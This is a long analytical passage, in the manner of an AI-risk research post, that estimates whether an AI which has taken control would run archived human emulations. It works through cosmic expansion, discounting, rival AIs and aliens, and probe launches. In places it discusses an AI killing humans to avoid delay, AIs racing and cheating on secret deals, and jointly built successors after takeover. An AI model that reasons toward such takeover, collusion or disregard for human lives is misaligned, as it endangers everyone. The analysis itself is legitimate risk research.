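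Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives the best-known case for counting the loss from delay in absolute terms. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, to have 10¹³ stars. He estimates that each star's energy could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷, a hundred times Carlsmith's central figure. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ people at once. Each second of delay in colonizing it loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If people can only live as biological humans, with ten billion around an average star, each second of delay still loses more than 10¹³ lives.

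Unlike Ord, Bostrom treats each second before colonization as a second of computing lost for good, even though the stars are still there afterwards. This is right if the AI can only use starlight as it arrives. If it can release the energy in the stars' mass at any time, a late start only postpones most of that computing, and Ord's count of permanent losses is the better measure.

Bostrom nonetheless argues that cutting the risk of failing to colonize at all by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years to someone who wants as many good lives as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years. Ord's numbers would justify an even longer delay, since the affectable universe takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* applies the same reasoning to a ten-year delay, which would lose perhaps a billionth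 of all attainable value, while a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe would lose a thousandth.

Whether an AI should count shares or stars depends on what it wants. Suppose that it values having *R* stars at *f*(*R*), and that a delay takes away a small share δ of them. Its loss is approximately

δ × *R* × *f*′(*R*)

If the AI values every star equally, then *f*(*R*) = *R* and the loss is δ*R*, the number of stars lost. If it values each doubling of its stars equally, then *f*(*R*) = ln *R* and the loss is δ, the share of stars lost, whether the affectable universe has 10²¹ stars or 10²³.

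Suppose an AI of the first kind wants as much of something as possible (say, paperclips) but would give up as many as a million stars to run everyone. It would refuse a five-day delay, which would lose it three billion stars. It would wait until the delay had fallen to about two and a half minutes, after some 26 doublings. If it would give up only one star, it would wait for about 46 doublings. Reaching that point would take about 0.3 per cent of the computing power of a Dyson swarm, so the AI could do it without leaving the solar system.

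If an AI with many drives gave each one a share of its resources, and a billionth went to its interest in humans, that share would be a trillion stars. This is more than three hundred times the number lost to a five-day delay. Christiano's and Redwood Research's arguments apply much better to an AI like this than to the paperclip maker.

Some goals take only limited resources to achieve. An AI that wanted to prove one theorem or keep one machine safe might have no use for most galaxies. Losing three billion stars would then matter to it only if it might need them later to deal with something unexpected.

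An AI that wanted as many human lives as possible would have the strongest reason to wait. Losing three billion stars would mean giving up a vast number of future people for the sake of eight billion. But this AI wouldn't need an archive of us, since it wouldn't care which people existed.

Delay matters differently to an AI that cares about the people who already exist. Bostrom concludes that human utilitarians with this view should want technology to advance quickly, because people alive today may die of old age before they can benefit. An archive removes that deadline, since stored people don't age. Such an AI could wait if it trusted its archive, but the more it doubted the archive, the more reason it would have to start running the stored people earlier.

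The inequality that determines whether waiting is better also sets how sure the AI must be that it will run people later. Suppose the AI measures by shares, so that a five-day delay loses it 3 × 10⁻¹² of everything it values, and that running people is worth a billionth of everything it values. Even if storage used no resources, the AI should wait only if it is at least 99.7 per cent sure that it will still be able and willing to run them later. If running people is worth a millionth, it has to be 99.9997 per cent sure.

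### If dark energy is weakening

All of these numbers depend on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion speed up. Ord assumes that its density never changes, as the standard model does. This means that *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, is −1. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are within reach. If *w* is above −1/3, the expansion stops accelerating and the limit disappears. If *w* is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

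The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has been testing the assumption that dark energy is constant by mapping millions of galaxies. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) combines DESI's measurements with the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. A model with changing dark energy fits the combined data better than the standard model at 2.7 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a preference that strong about once in 140 tries. Adding supernova data raises it to 3.2 sigma, or about once in 700. Physicists usually claim a discovery only at 5 sigma. The preference without supernovae has weakened slightly since 2025, when a similar comparison gave 3.1 sigma.

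The preference for changing dark energy also depends on the statistical method. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) compares an approximate test, which strongly favours it, with another group's exact calculation, which gives it weak support at best and sometimes favours the standard model. A further measurement of how galaxies cluster also moved the results closer to the standard model. DESI's full five-year analysis, covering 47 million galaxies and quasars, is due in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*.

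The DESI analyses usually assume that *w* changes in a straight line as space grows:

*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

where *a* is again the size of space, with today as 1. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists the 2025 results. With supernovae included, the best fit is *w*₀ = −0.838 and *w*ₐ = −0.62. If that line continued into the future, *w* would rise past −1/3 by the time distances had grown by about 80 per cent, and the acceleration would be over.

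But the line was only meant to fit the past. *Quintessential interpretation of the evolving dark energy in light of DESI* (2024) describes two futures in which dark energy decays. In one, it settles at a lower positive density and the expansion speeds up again, more gently. In the other, the universe eventually collapses. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find a 93.8 per cent preference for a change that may end in collapse, though only within one model of dark energy. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports a rebuttal by Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton and his colleagues to a November 2025 claim that the expansion is already slowing down.

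If dark energy weakens but the expansion goes on accelerating, a year's delay can lose a smaller share of the affectable universe and yet more galaxies. The affectable universe would be larger than Ord's estimate, but its radius would still shrink by one light-year a year, because light leaving now travels through space of today's size whatever happens later. If the radius were 33 billion light-years instead of 16.5 billion, a year's delay would lose one part in 11 billion, about half Ord's share. It would also lose about twelve galaxies instead of three, because the edge would have four times the area.

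If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating for good, no galaxy would move permanently out of reach, and this part of the case for waiting would disappear. Ord doubts that the AI could then have unlimited resources, because most matter may have decayed by the time probes reach the most distant places, and other civilizations would claim territory on every side. The only lasting loss from a delay might be the territory that those civilizations claimed first.

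If the universe were instead going to collapse in 20 billion years, each year of delay would use up one part in 20 billion of the time remaining. The EA Forum entry, drawing on a 2013 post by Christiano, gives a general reason to expect such small losses. The cosmos has existed for about ten billion years, so it would be surprising if its usefulness were now declining much faster than one part in ten billion a year. Discoveries about dark energy could greatly change the number of stars at stake, but they are unlikely to make the loss from a five-day delay a large share of the total.

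### If the AI is impatient

An AI that discounts the future, valuing things less the later they come, could lose far more value from discounting during a delay than from galaxies receding. If it discounts by 1 per cent a year, putting off all its plans by five days reduces their value by about one part in 7,000, which is 50 million times the share of galaxies it would lose. Discounting matters more than the expansion of the universe at any rate above one part in 5 billion a year. At that rate, the AI would still give half weight to events 3.5 billion years away.

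Christiano says an AI with a high discount rate might kill people because it doesn't want to delay colonizing space. Redwood Research is generally optimistic, but it thinks a very small motive to keep humans alive might not be enough if the AI loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of about 0.001 per cent a year is enough to reach that level. Redwood Research adds that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from power that arrives late and has more reason to accept a deal from humans.

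An impatient AI that discounts everything also discounts the benefit of running people, so a long wait makes that benefit less attractive to it. Impatience therefore wouldn't necessarily lead it to leave people in the archive for longer.

Let *W* be the value of everything else the AI plans to do, *V* the value of running people, *r* its discount rate, *K* its computing power and *g* the rate at which *K* grows. Running everyone now delays its other plans by about *D*/(*gK*), which costs it *rWD*/(*gK*). If it waits a short time Δ, its computers multiply and this cost falls by a fraction *g*Δ, which saves *rW*(*D*/*K*)Δ. Waiting also puts off the benefit of running people, which costs it *rV*Δ. The discount rate appears on both sides and cancels out, so the AI does best to start when

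*D*/*K* = *V*/*W*

The AI should start running people when the share of its computers they need has fallen to their share of what it cares about. If that share is a thousandth, it starts when its computing capacity reaches 1,000 times *D*, after about 18 doublings. If it is a millionth, the AI starts after about 28 doublings. At one doubling a year, both waits would be under 30 years.

This holds if the discount rate is well below the growth rate and the AI is as impatient about running people as about everything else. An AI that was eager to expand but didn't care when it ran people would have no such reason to start running them, and could leave them in the archive for much longer.

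## What changes if rival AIs or alien civilizations are competing?

An AI with no rivals could run everyone's minds with a few days' delay to its growth, and it would lose only trillionths of what it could ever reach. The delay matters more if there is a rival, which may take whatever the AI was too slow to claim. The rival could be another AI on Earth or a civilization from a distant star, and its distance greatly affects how much the delay matters.

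### Two AIs on one planet

Christiano argues in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a lead of a couple of days adds hardly anything to what a whole society ends up with, but can give one actor a much larger share than its competitors. He thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since an AI in a conflict may have to grow as fast as it can.

Suppose two AIs each have 100 times *D*, the computing power needed to run all eight billion people, and both double their computers every year. One sets aside *D*, or one per cent of its machines, to run everyone. The rest keep doubling, so it has 99 growing machines for every 100 of its rival's. If the two eventually divide everything in proportion to those machines, it gets 99/199, or 49.75 per cent, instead of 50, a loss of a quarter of one per cent of the total. A lone AI that did the same would delay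 its growth by five days and lose about three trillionths of the total, so having a rival makes the loss nearly a billion times as large.

The gap widens if the AI keeps one per cent of its machines for people as it grows. By the time its rival has doubled *n* times, the AI has 2^(−*n*/100) times as many machines as the rival. After 55 doublings, roughly the number needed to get from the world's chips in March 2026 to a Dyson swarm, the AI's share of their combined machines would be 41 per cent. After 100 doublings it would be a third.

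Dividing things in proportion to machines may understate how much a small advantage would matter in a war. Suppose each AI's chance of winning is proportional to its machines raised to the power *m*. With *m* = 1, the AI that runs people wins 49.75 per cent of the time, as before. With *m* = 10 it wins 47.5 per cent of the time, and with *m* = 100 only 27 per cent.

A race to the stars could be even more lopsided. If two AIs launch equally fast probes from the same planet, the one that launches first reaches every star first. If the first to arrive keeps the star, a five-day lead is enough to claim every star the leader has the probes to reach. But if the follower's probes were 0.1 per cent faster, they would overtake the leader's after about 14 years, when the leader had claimed only a few dozen stars. Both AIs would therefore have good reason to spend their early computing power on designing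 better probes, and little of it on people.

According to Redwood Research, a race between AIs would defeat a slight motive to keep humans alive only if the AIs failed to coordinate and keeping humans alive took a substantial fraction of the resources of any AI that tried it alone. Redwood estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that a slight motive would fail for any of the reasons it lists, including competition, impatience and mistakes.

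Once computers are plentiful, an AI gives up little by running people. If the AIs divide everything in proportion to their machines, an AI that holds a share *s* and gives up a small fraction *x* of its machines loses about (1 − *s*)*x* of its final holdings. That is *x*/2 with two equal AIs and nearly *x* with many small ones. Against one equal rival, an AI whose interest in people is a billionth of everything it cares about wouldn't find running everyone worthwhile until it had about 500 million times *D*, 37 or 38 doublings after March 2026. A lone AI with the same interest would find it worthwhile by the ninth doubling. At one doubling a year, the race would delay running people by almost three decades. If the winner took everything, the delay could last until somebody won.

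How long AIs would race is disputed. Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race might end before any AI had enough computers to run everyone, and the winner would face the same choice as an AI that never had a rival. The race would still matter to people if the AIs had to decide during it whether to scan them.

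### Could the AIs make a deal?

If each AI gives up half a per cent of its machines so that together they provide *D*, neither falls behind the other. Both reach every later milestone about two and a half days late, which loses each of them a trillionth or two. The enormous loss in the example came entirely from one AI slowing down while the other didn't.

Each AI would still prefer the other to contribute everything. If one of them secretly put its half per cent back into growth, it would end up with about an eighth of a percentage point more of the total. An AI with no interest in people would need some other reason to join. The AI that cares about people could promise it a billionth of its own eventual stars in return for cooperating, which is several hundred times what the other AI would lose by slowing down. The gains from such deals so far exceed the losses that terms should be easy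 to find, but the AIs would have difficulty trusting each other.

An outsider can measure a data centre's power use and heat output, but can't easily tell whether it is running human minds or designing weapons. A deal between rival AIs would therefore be easier to police if it covered things both sides can count. Each AI could hand over an agreed number of machines at the start to a jointly guarded site. Neither would then have a continuing promise to break, although one could still seize the site.

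Without a shared site, each AI could threaten to stop keeping the agreement as soon as it caught the other cheating. How well this works depends on how quickly it would notice. At a one-year doubling time, an AI that put one per cent of its machines back to work for a day before being caught would gain about two parts in 100,000. At a two-week doubling time it would gain about five parts in 10,000, some 26 times as much. With faster growth, cheating therefore has to be detected sooner to keep the gain small.

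The AIs could also replace themselves with a jointly designed successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 is created this way and ends up in charge. Once one system controls all the machines, it has no rival left to race against. But each side would have to check that the other had not made the new system secretly loyal to itself, and both would have to give up their weapons at about the same time.

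A treaty to divide space would address the race more directly. Two AIs could draw a plane through the sun and each take half of the sky. An AI that delayed for five days would then lose only the galaxies in its own half that moved out of reach during the delay, however fast its rival's probes travelled. To enforce the treaty, the AIs might inspect each other's probes before launch, or send probes that carry agents of both.

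Borders might be easier to keep once each side had settled its territory. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, assumes that the first civilization to reach a galaxy owns all of it, because self-copying spacecraft could fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to travel between galaxies. A latecomer would face a rival that already occupied the whole galaxy. Rival AIs on Earth have no such protection, since a missile could reach a factory within minutes.

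An AI that expects to be much stronger next year has the least reason to sign an agreement now, and its rival has the most reason to attack before then. The two might also disagree about who would win a war, and each would then demand more than half. But a war would destroy factories that both want and delay both of them. Even if it delayed the winner by only a month, the winner would lose far more growth than it would by contributing its share of the resources needed to run everyone at 100 times *D*. If superintelligences are good at finding agreements, they have strong reason to find this one. But nobody has seen such AIs bargain, and the main reason for optimism is how much they would waste by failing to agree.

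### Civilizations that grab galaxies

The race with alien civilizations, if there is one, is already under way. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes "grabby" civilizations, which expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. No new grabby civilization can arise inside a region that one already controls.

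Humans seem to have appeared early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and many small stars will shine for trillions of years. Humans look even earlier if life has to pass several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet's lifetime. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ, which strongly favours planets that stay habitable for longer. On this model, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would explain why humans appeared early. They would fill the universe before most of that later life could arise, so any civilization that finds the universe still empty must be early.

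Hanson and colleagues estimate each of the model's three parameters from one kind of evidence:

- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and about 1.1 billion years remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life. If hard steps are spread evenly over Earth's habitable period, as the model predicts, the first figure implies about twelve and the second about four. They use 6 as a middle value.
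- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from today's date, which they treat as typical of the dates when such civilizations begin.
- The speed comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would be visible as regions larger than the full moon. Light from fast ones arrives only shortly before they do, so observers seldom get to see them. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky poorly, and they conclude that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

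The grabby aliens model implies that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of simulated meeting times runs from 490 million to 2.2 billion years, and 1 per cent of simulated civilizations meet a neighbour within 19 million years.

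On this view, each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which would fill a sphere with a radius of about 0.2 to 1.5 billion light-years at the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use. Ord's affectable universe has about 20 billion galaxies, so other civilizations would take most of what an AI could reach in an empty universe.

Other work points to similar distances. Olson's first model of this kind, *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), treats civilizations as spheres that appear at random and grow until they meet, like bubbles in boiling water. A later version, *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), has only two free parameters once the cosmology and the history of planet formation are fixed, namely how fast civilizations expand and how often they appear. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026),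 a review of ways to look for alien technology, cites Olson's work for a distance on the order of a billion light-years to the regions such civilizations occupy. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, finds conditions under which nobody would see any of these civilizations even if they had already taken a substantial fraction of the universe.

### What a year's delay loses to aliens

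Suppose that an alien civilization is at a distance *L* on today's map of the galaxies, that both sides expand at speed *v*, and that the AI starts a time *T* after the aliens do. Ignoring the stretching of space, the AI's frontier meets theirs at a distance from Earth of

*r* = (*L* − *vT*)/2

Each further year of delay moves the meeting point closer by *v*/2, which is half a light-year if both expand at nearly the speed of light. The stretching of space slows both frontiers equally on the map, so the half light-year stays the same. If the frontiers meet a billion light-years out in every direction, the share of the AI's territory that a year's delay loses is

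3 × 0.5 / 1,000,000,000 = 1.5 parts in a billion

This is seven or eight times the loss from receding galaxies, which is one part in 5 billion. The five-day delay from running everyone at 100 times *D* would lose about 20 parts in a trillion instead of 3. An AI that measured its losses as shares could cancel the difference by waiting for three more doublings.

If there are aliens, delaying by a year loses the AI fewer galaxies than the three it would lose without them. The shell it loses is half a light-year thick and a billion light-years in radius, and contains about 0.006 galaxies on average, so the AI has about a 1 in 180 chance of losing a galaxy. An AI that wants as many stars as possible and values every star equally therefore has less reason to hurry if there are aliens, because the distant galaxies are out of its reach however soon it leaves.

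An AI with a single neighbour loses less territory. Olson calculates that the boundary between two civilizations that neither share resources nor fight over them is a hyperboloid, a curved sheet that bends around whichever civilization started later. By his formulas, if both expand at nearly the speed of light, an AI with one rival that starts at the same moment two billion light-years away would get about 54 per cent of the territory it would have had alone. A year's delay would lose it about 0.6 parts in a billion of that territory, a figure that includes the galaxies that recede out of reach.

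Olson also finds that being second can matter a great deal when the lead is long. If an AI could already see one expanding civilization as it set out, that civilization would have a head start of up to billions of years. At expansion speeds above about three-quarters of the speed of light, better technology would then leave the newcomer with less, because the older civilization would have been using the same technology for longer. Two visible neighbours could hem it in on every side. These losses come from arriving hundreds of millions of years late, so the AI's decisions about emulations in its first decades could do little to change them.

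### How firm is the alien estimate?

The weakest part of the argument is the hard-steps model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) presents substantive arguments against it. If advanced life is more likely than the model assumes, humans may not be surprisingly early, and then no deadline is needed to explain when they appeared.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) avoids the dispute with a simpler model that has no hard steps. In it, expanding civilizations arise in galaxies at a constant rate and spread at a constant speed. One scenario assumes that they could first arise 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and that they spread at a tenth of the speed of light. They would then fill half the universe today if one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Filling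 99.9 per cent takes a rate only about ten times higher.

At Kipping's galaxy density, civilizations in the half-full universe start about 1.5 billion light-years apart in the slow case and 15 billion in the fast one. If their frontiers meet halfway, a year's delay loses about 0.2 parts in a billion in both cases, because the slow civilizations are closer together but the delay moves their border only a tenth as much. This is about the same as the loss from receding galaxies. In the 99.9 per cent universe the loss roughly doubles. Kipping doesn't extend the model into the far future, where star formation runs down, so the model gives no date for when frontiers would meet.

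Estimates of how full the universe is depend largely on how one reasons from the fact that humans exist. Kipping compares two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, one reasons as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and humans living in an untouched region is only weak evidence of how much of the rest is taken. Under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to theories with more observers like us, the favoured universe is about 63 per cent full.

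In Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson answers criticisms from a video by Kipping. Kipping thought that planets around small stars might never support advanced life, which would explain why humans appeared so early without any need for aliens. Hanson agrees that small stars pose more obstacles but is optimistic about planets covered by oceans. Kipping also objected that near-light speeds make the theory impossible to disprove. Hanson replies that we will learn from engineering how fast travel can be, long before we meet any aliens, and that designs for 15 per cent of the speed of light already look promising. In reply to the astronomer Avi Loeb, he says he inferred the high speed from the data. Kipping's alternative is that intelligent life is common but almost never expands, which Hanson finds hard to believe because the pressures to expand would be so strong.

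Two more papers question what an empty sky implies about aliens. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds a tension between the grabby aliens hypothesis and the cosmological principle, the assumption that our region of the universe is typical, but counts it in the hypothesis's favor that astronomers could in principle test it by observing distant galaxies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine civilizations might spread without leaving marks that telescopes would notice. An empty sky would then be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and it would no longer show that expanders are fast. Hanson and colleagues also allow for this case and expect lower expansion speeds in it.

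None of these disputes is likely to make an AI lose much territory by delaying five days. To lose a millionth of its territory, the AI would have to meet the aliens' frontier about 20,000 light-years away, well inside the Milky Way. The two sides would also have to start expanding within about 40,000 years of each other, or one would reach the other's home before the other had started. That would be an extraordinary coincidence in a universe 13.8 billion years old.

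The table compares the effects of the same five-day delay against different rivals. It assumes that the AIs' computers double every year, that everyone expands at nearly the speed of light, and that the alien frontiers and the rival AI start level.

| Rival | Share of its eventual territory that the AI loses |
|---|---|
| None | 3 parts in a trillion |
| One alien civilization, two billion light-years away | 9 parts in a trillion |
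| Alien civilizations on all sides, meeting a billion light-years out | 20 parts in a trillion |
| An AI of equal size on Earth, with everything divided in proportion | half a per cent |
| An AI of equal size on Earth, with each star going to whoever arrives first | up to everything |

Only a nearby rival could make early computing power valuable enough to rule out running people, and only if the AIs failed to reach an agreement and kept racing after they had enough computers to run everyone. If they agreed on how to divide space, each would be in the same position as an AI with no nearby rival, and a moderate interest in people would again be enough for it to start running them within a couple of dozen doublings.

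## When would the shortage end?

An AI that wants as much of the universe as possible needs its early computers to prepare probes for other galaxies. Once the probes have left, more computers at home would add little to what the AI ends up with, so the main reason to keep people archived would disappear.

The most detailed estimate of how long this takes is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the universe has had so much time to produce them, which is even more surprising if one civilization could easily settle millions of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows, whether or not anyone can build it yet. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able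 to do any task that can be done.

### Taking Mercury apart

The fleet's power would come from a Dyson swarm, which Armstrong and Sandberg propose building from Mercury. A sphere around the sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, and half of Mercury's mass would be enough to cover it with iron mirrors half a millimetre thick. The mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, which would supply the power to mine Mercury for more mirrors.

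Their calculation has five assumptions:

- Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet. The rest goes into processing the material, or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

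With these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

A rough calculation supports the figure. One square kilometre of collectors delivers about 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of that lifts 33 kilograms a second off Mercury. In five years, it lifts enough for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. If *A*(*t*) is the area of the collectors after *t* years, then

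d*A*/d*t* = (670/5) × *A*(*t* − 5)

because material that leaves the planet today produces power only five years later. The area ends up doubling about every eight and a half months. By this equation, dismantling Mercury takes about 35 years, four more than Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, and the last of the material needs another five years to become collectors.

The five-year processing time affects the timeline most. If it were one year, Mercury would be gone in about ten. Starting with a thousand square kilometres of panels would save only about seven years. These estimates exclude the time an AI would need to build enough industry on Earth to reach Mercury.

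Running all eight billion people on today's chips takes 2.7 terawatts, the output of about 900 square kilometres of these collectors. In the equation, the swarm reaches that size soon after year 10, and is about 250 times larger by year 15 and 57,000 times larger by year 20. If power were the only limit on growth, running everyone from year 15 would delay the swarm's growth by about a day and a half, and starting in year 20 would delay it by about ten minutes. The AI would therefore lose very little by running people long before it had finished the swarm.

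### Launching the probes

Each probe carries a *replicator*, a machine that can build copies of itself and anything else the AI wants from the material it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and its manipulator arms. Their model is the acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into an oak tree. Their upper limit is 500 tons, the weight of a self-copying probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 with very cautious assumptions.

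Launchers in the solar system, such as long rows of electromagnets, bring the probes up to speed. The probes then coast and need rockets only to slow down at their destination. The table shows how long the launches would take if the whole swarm powered them.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each galaxy | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-ton replicators |
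|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of light speed | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the paper's title are the launch time for the fusion probes, the slowest of the four launches. These probes could reach only about a fifth as many galaxies as probes at 99 per cent of light speed. The last row is for probes aimed at very distant galaxies and arriving slowly, because the expansion of space has slowed them relative to their surroundings.

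The expansion also explains why slow probes do so badly, because a coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe launched at half the speed of light can reach galaxies that are now about 4 billion light-years away, whereas one that kept up that speed could reach galaxies more than 8 billion light-years away. An AI could avoid some of that loss by stopping on the way to build new launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because they count only bright galaxies.

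Running everyone would take about two parts in a hundred trillion of the finished swarm's power, so it would delay the six-hour launch by less than a billionth of a second and the 11,400-year launch by about eight thousandths of a second.

### What could go wrong with the launch

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rockets the weakest parts of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. They assume that a probe can survive anything smaller and can fold down to a cross-section of one square centimetre. Even so, their design sends 40 probes to each galaxy so that one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, the most distant galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes each, and they say that travelling beyond the Local Group would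 become problematic.

Sandberg was more optimistic in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview with Muehlhauser on MIRI's website. If there is twice as much dust, a probe can safely travel half as far. He estimates that a single probe has a range of about 4 billion light-years, so it could cross the local supercluster even if there were 36 times as much dust as he expects. The Milky Way is harder, because it can be millions of times dustier than the space between galaxies. Probes there would need shields or would have to travel above the dusty disc. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that launching directly from the sun may be unfeasible, and suggest launch sites outside the galaxy. Reaching those would take about 10,000 years. That is about 700,000 times as long as the five-day delay from running everyone when an AI has 100 times the computers they need.

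The rockets are a problem because the fuel needed grows exponentially with the speed a probe has to lose. A fusion rocket needs 13.6 tonnes at launch to stop a 30-gram replicator from 80 per cent of light speed. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that it makes no practical difference whether the launches take six hours or 15 years, but inefficiency matters much more with heavy replicators. With 500-ton replicators and fusion reactors 45 per cent less efficient, he said, the launch would take a billion years. The rocket equation gives about half a billion years if "less efficient" means that the exhaust leaves 45 per cent more slowly, but only about a million if it means that the reactor releases 45 per cent less energy.

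An AI facing a billion-year launch would use its computers to look for a better design. Sandberg's most promising candidate is a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field drags against the thin gas around a galaxy. A calculation he cites suggests it could slow a probe from 99 per cent of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries, without fuel.

These objections could extend the launch from hours to thousands or millions of years, and make computers valuable for design work during that time. But they hardly change how much running people would delay the launch. Even in the billion-year case, powering eight billion emulations would add only about eleven minutes to it.

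### After the launch

When a probe reaches another galaxy, its replicator dismantles a planet, builds a swarm around the local star, and sends probes to other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes travel straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, so two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star within range. Each new colony uses its own star's power, so more machines in the solar system can help it only by finding better designs and sending them by radio or laser.

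Signals travel faster than probes, so the AI could keep improving its designs after launch. A probe at 80 per cent of light speed takes 1.25 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away, and a signal takes a billion. Ignoring the expansion of space, the AI could send instructions up to 250 million years after the launch and they would still arrive by the time the probe did. If the swarm also ran everyone, those 250 million years of research would take only about three minutes longer.

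The colonies could seldom help in return. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many messages a colony can exchange with its home galaxy before the expansion of space cuts them off. Olson treats the radius of the affectable universe, *R*ₘₐₓ, as a budget, and puts it at 16.6 billion light-years. A spacecraft travelling at a fraction *v* of light speed to a colony at distance *R* uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, and each message between the colony and home uses up another *R*. The farthest colony that can exchange *n* messages with home is therefore at distance

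*R*ₙ = *vR*ₘₐₓ / (1 + *vn*)

A fraction 1/(1 + *vn*)³ of the civilization's final volume lies within this distance. If probes travel at nearly the speed of light, colonies in only an eighth of the volume can send even one message home. No one in the home galaxy will ever learn whether the colonies in the other seven-eighths succeeded. A colony in the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, 6 million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages with home, and one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, about 70. Colonies in the Milky Way and the rest of the Local Group can exchange messages indefinitely.

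Olson applies this limit to an AI Bostrom described, which cares only about what happens near its home planet. Such an AI might still want other galaxies, because it could build computers there to work out better ways of using its resources at home. But a colony that can't send a message home would be no use to it, so it would have no reason to settle most of the galaxies within reach. It would also keep using computers at home to improve its defences as long as it found improvements worth making.

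An AI with wider goals would eventually have a swarm full of computers that no longer do much for its expansion. Before the launch, running people would slow the AI's growth and use resources it could spend on whatever it ultimately wants. After the launch, it would only use those resources. Running eight billion people for 80 years would take about 7 × 10²¹ joules on today's chips, which the sun gives off in 18 millionths of a second. Converting 76 tonnes of matter entirely into energy would release the same amount.

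From then on, the AI would gain by waiting only if it expected computing to need less energy later. It could design better computers, which might take decades or centuries. It could also wait for the universe to get colder.

### A colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a patient civilization should gather its resources now and do most of its computing in the distant future. They call this *aestivation*, after the summer sleep of some animals. They offer it as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, since alien civilizations might exist but stay mostly inactive until the universe has cooled.

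The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature, measured from absolute zero, of whatever absorbs the heat. To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell to zero whatever it held before. The cell could have been in either of two states and is now certain to be in one, so it has become more orderly. By the second law of thermodynamics, something else must become at least as much more disorderly, usually by absorbing heat. A colder object needs less heat to become more disorderly by the same amount.

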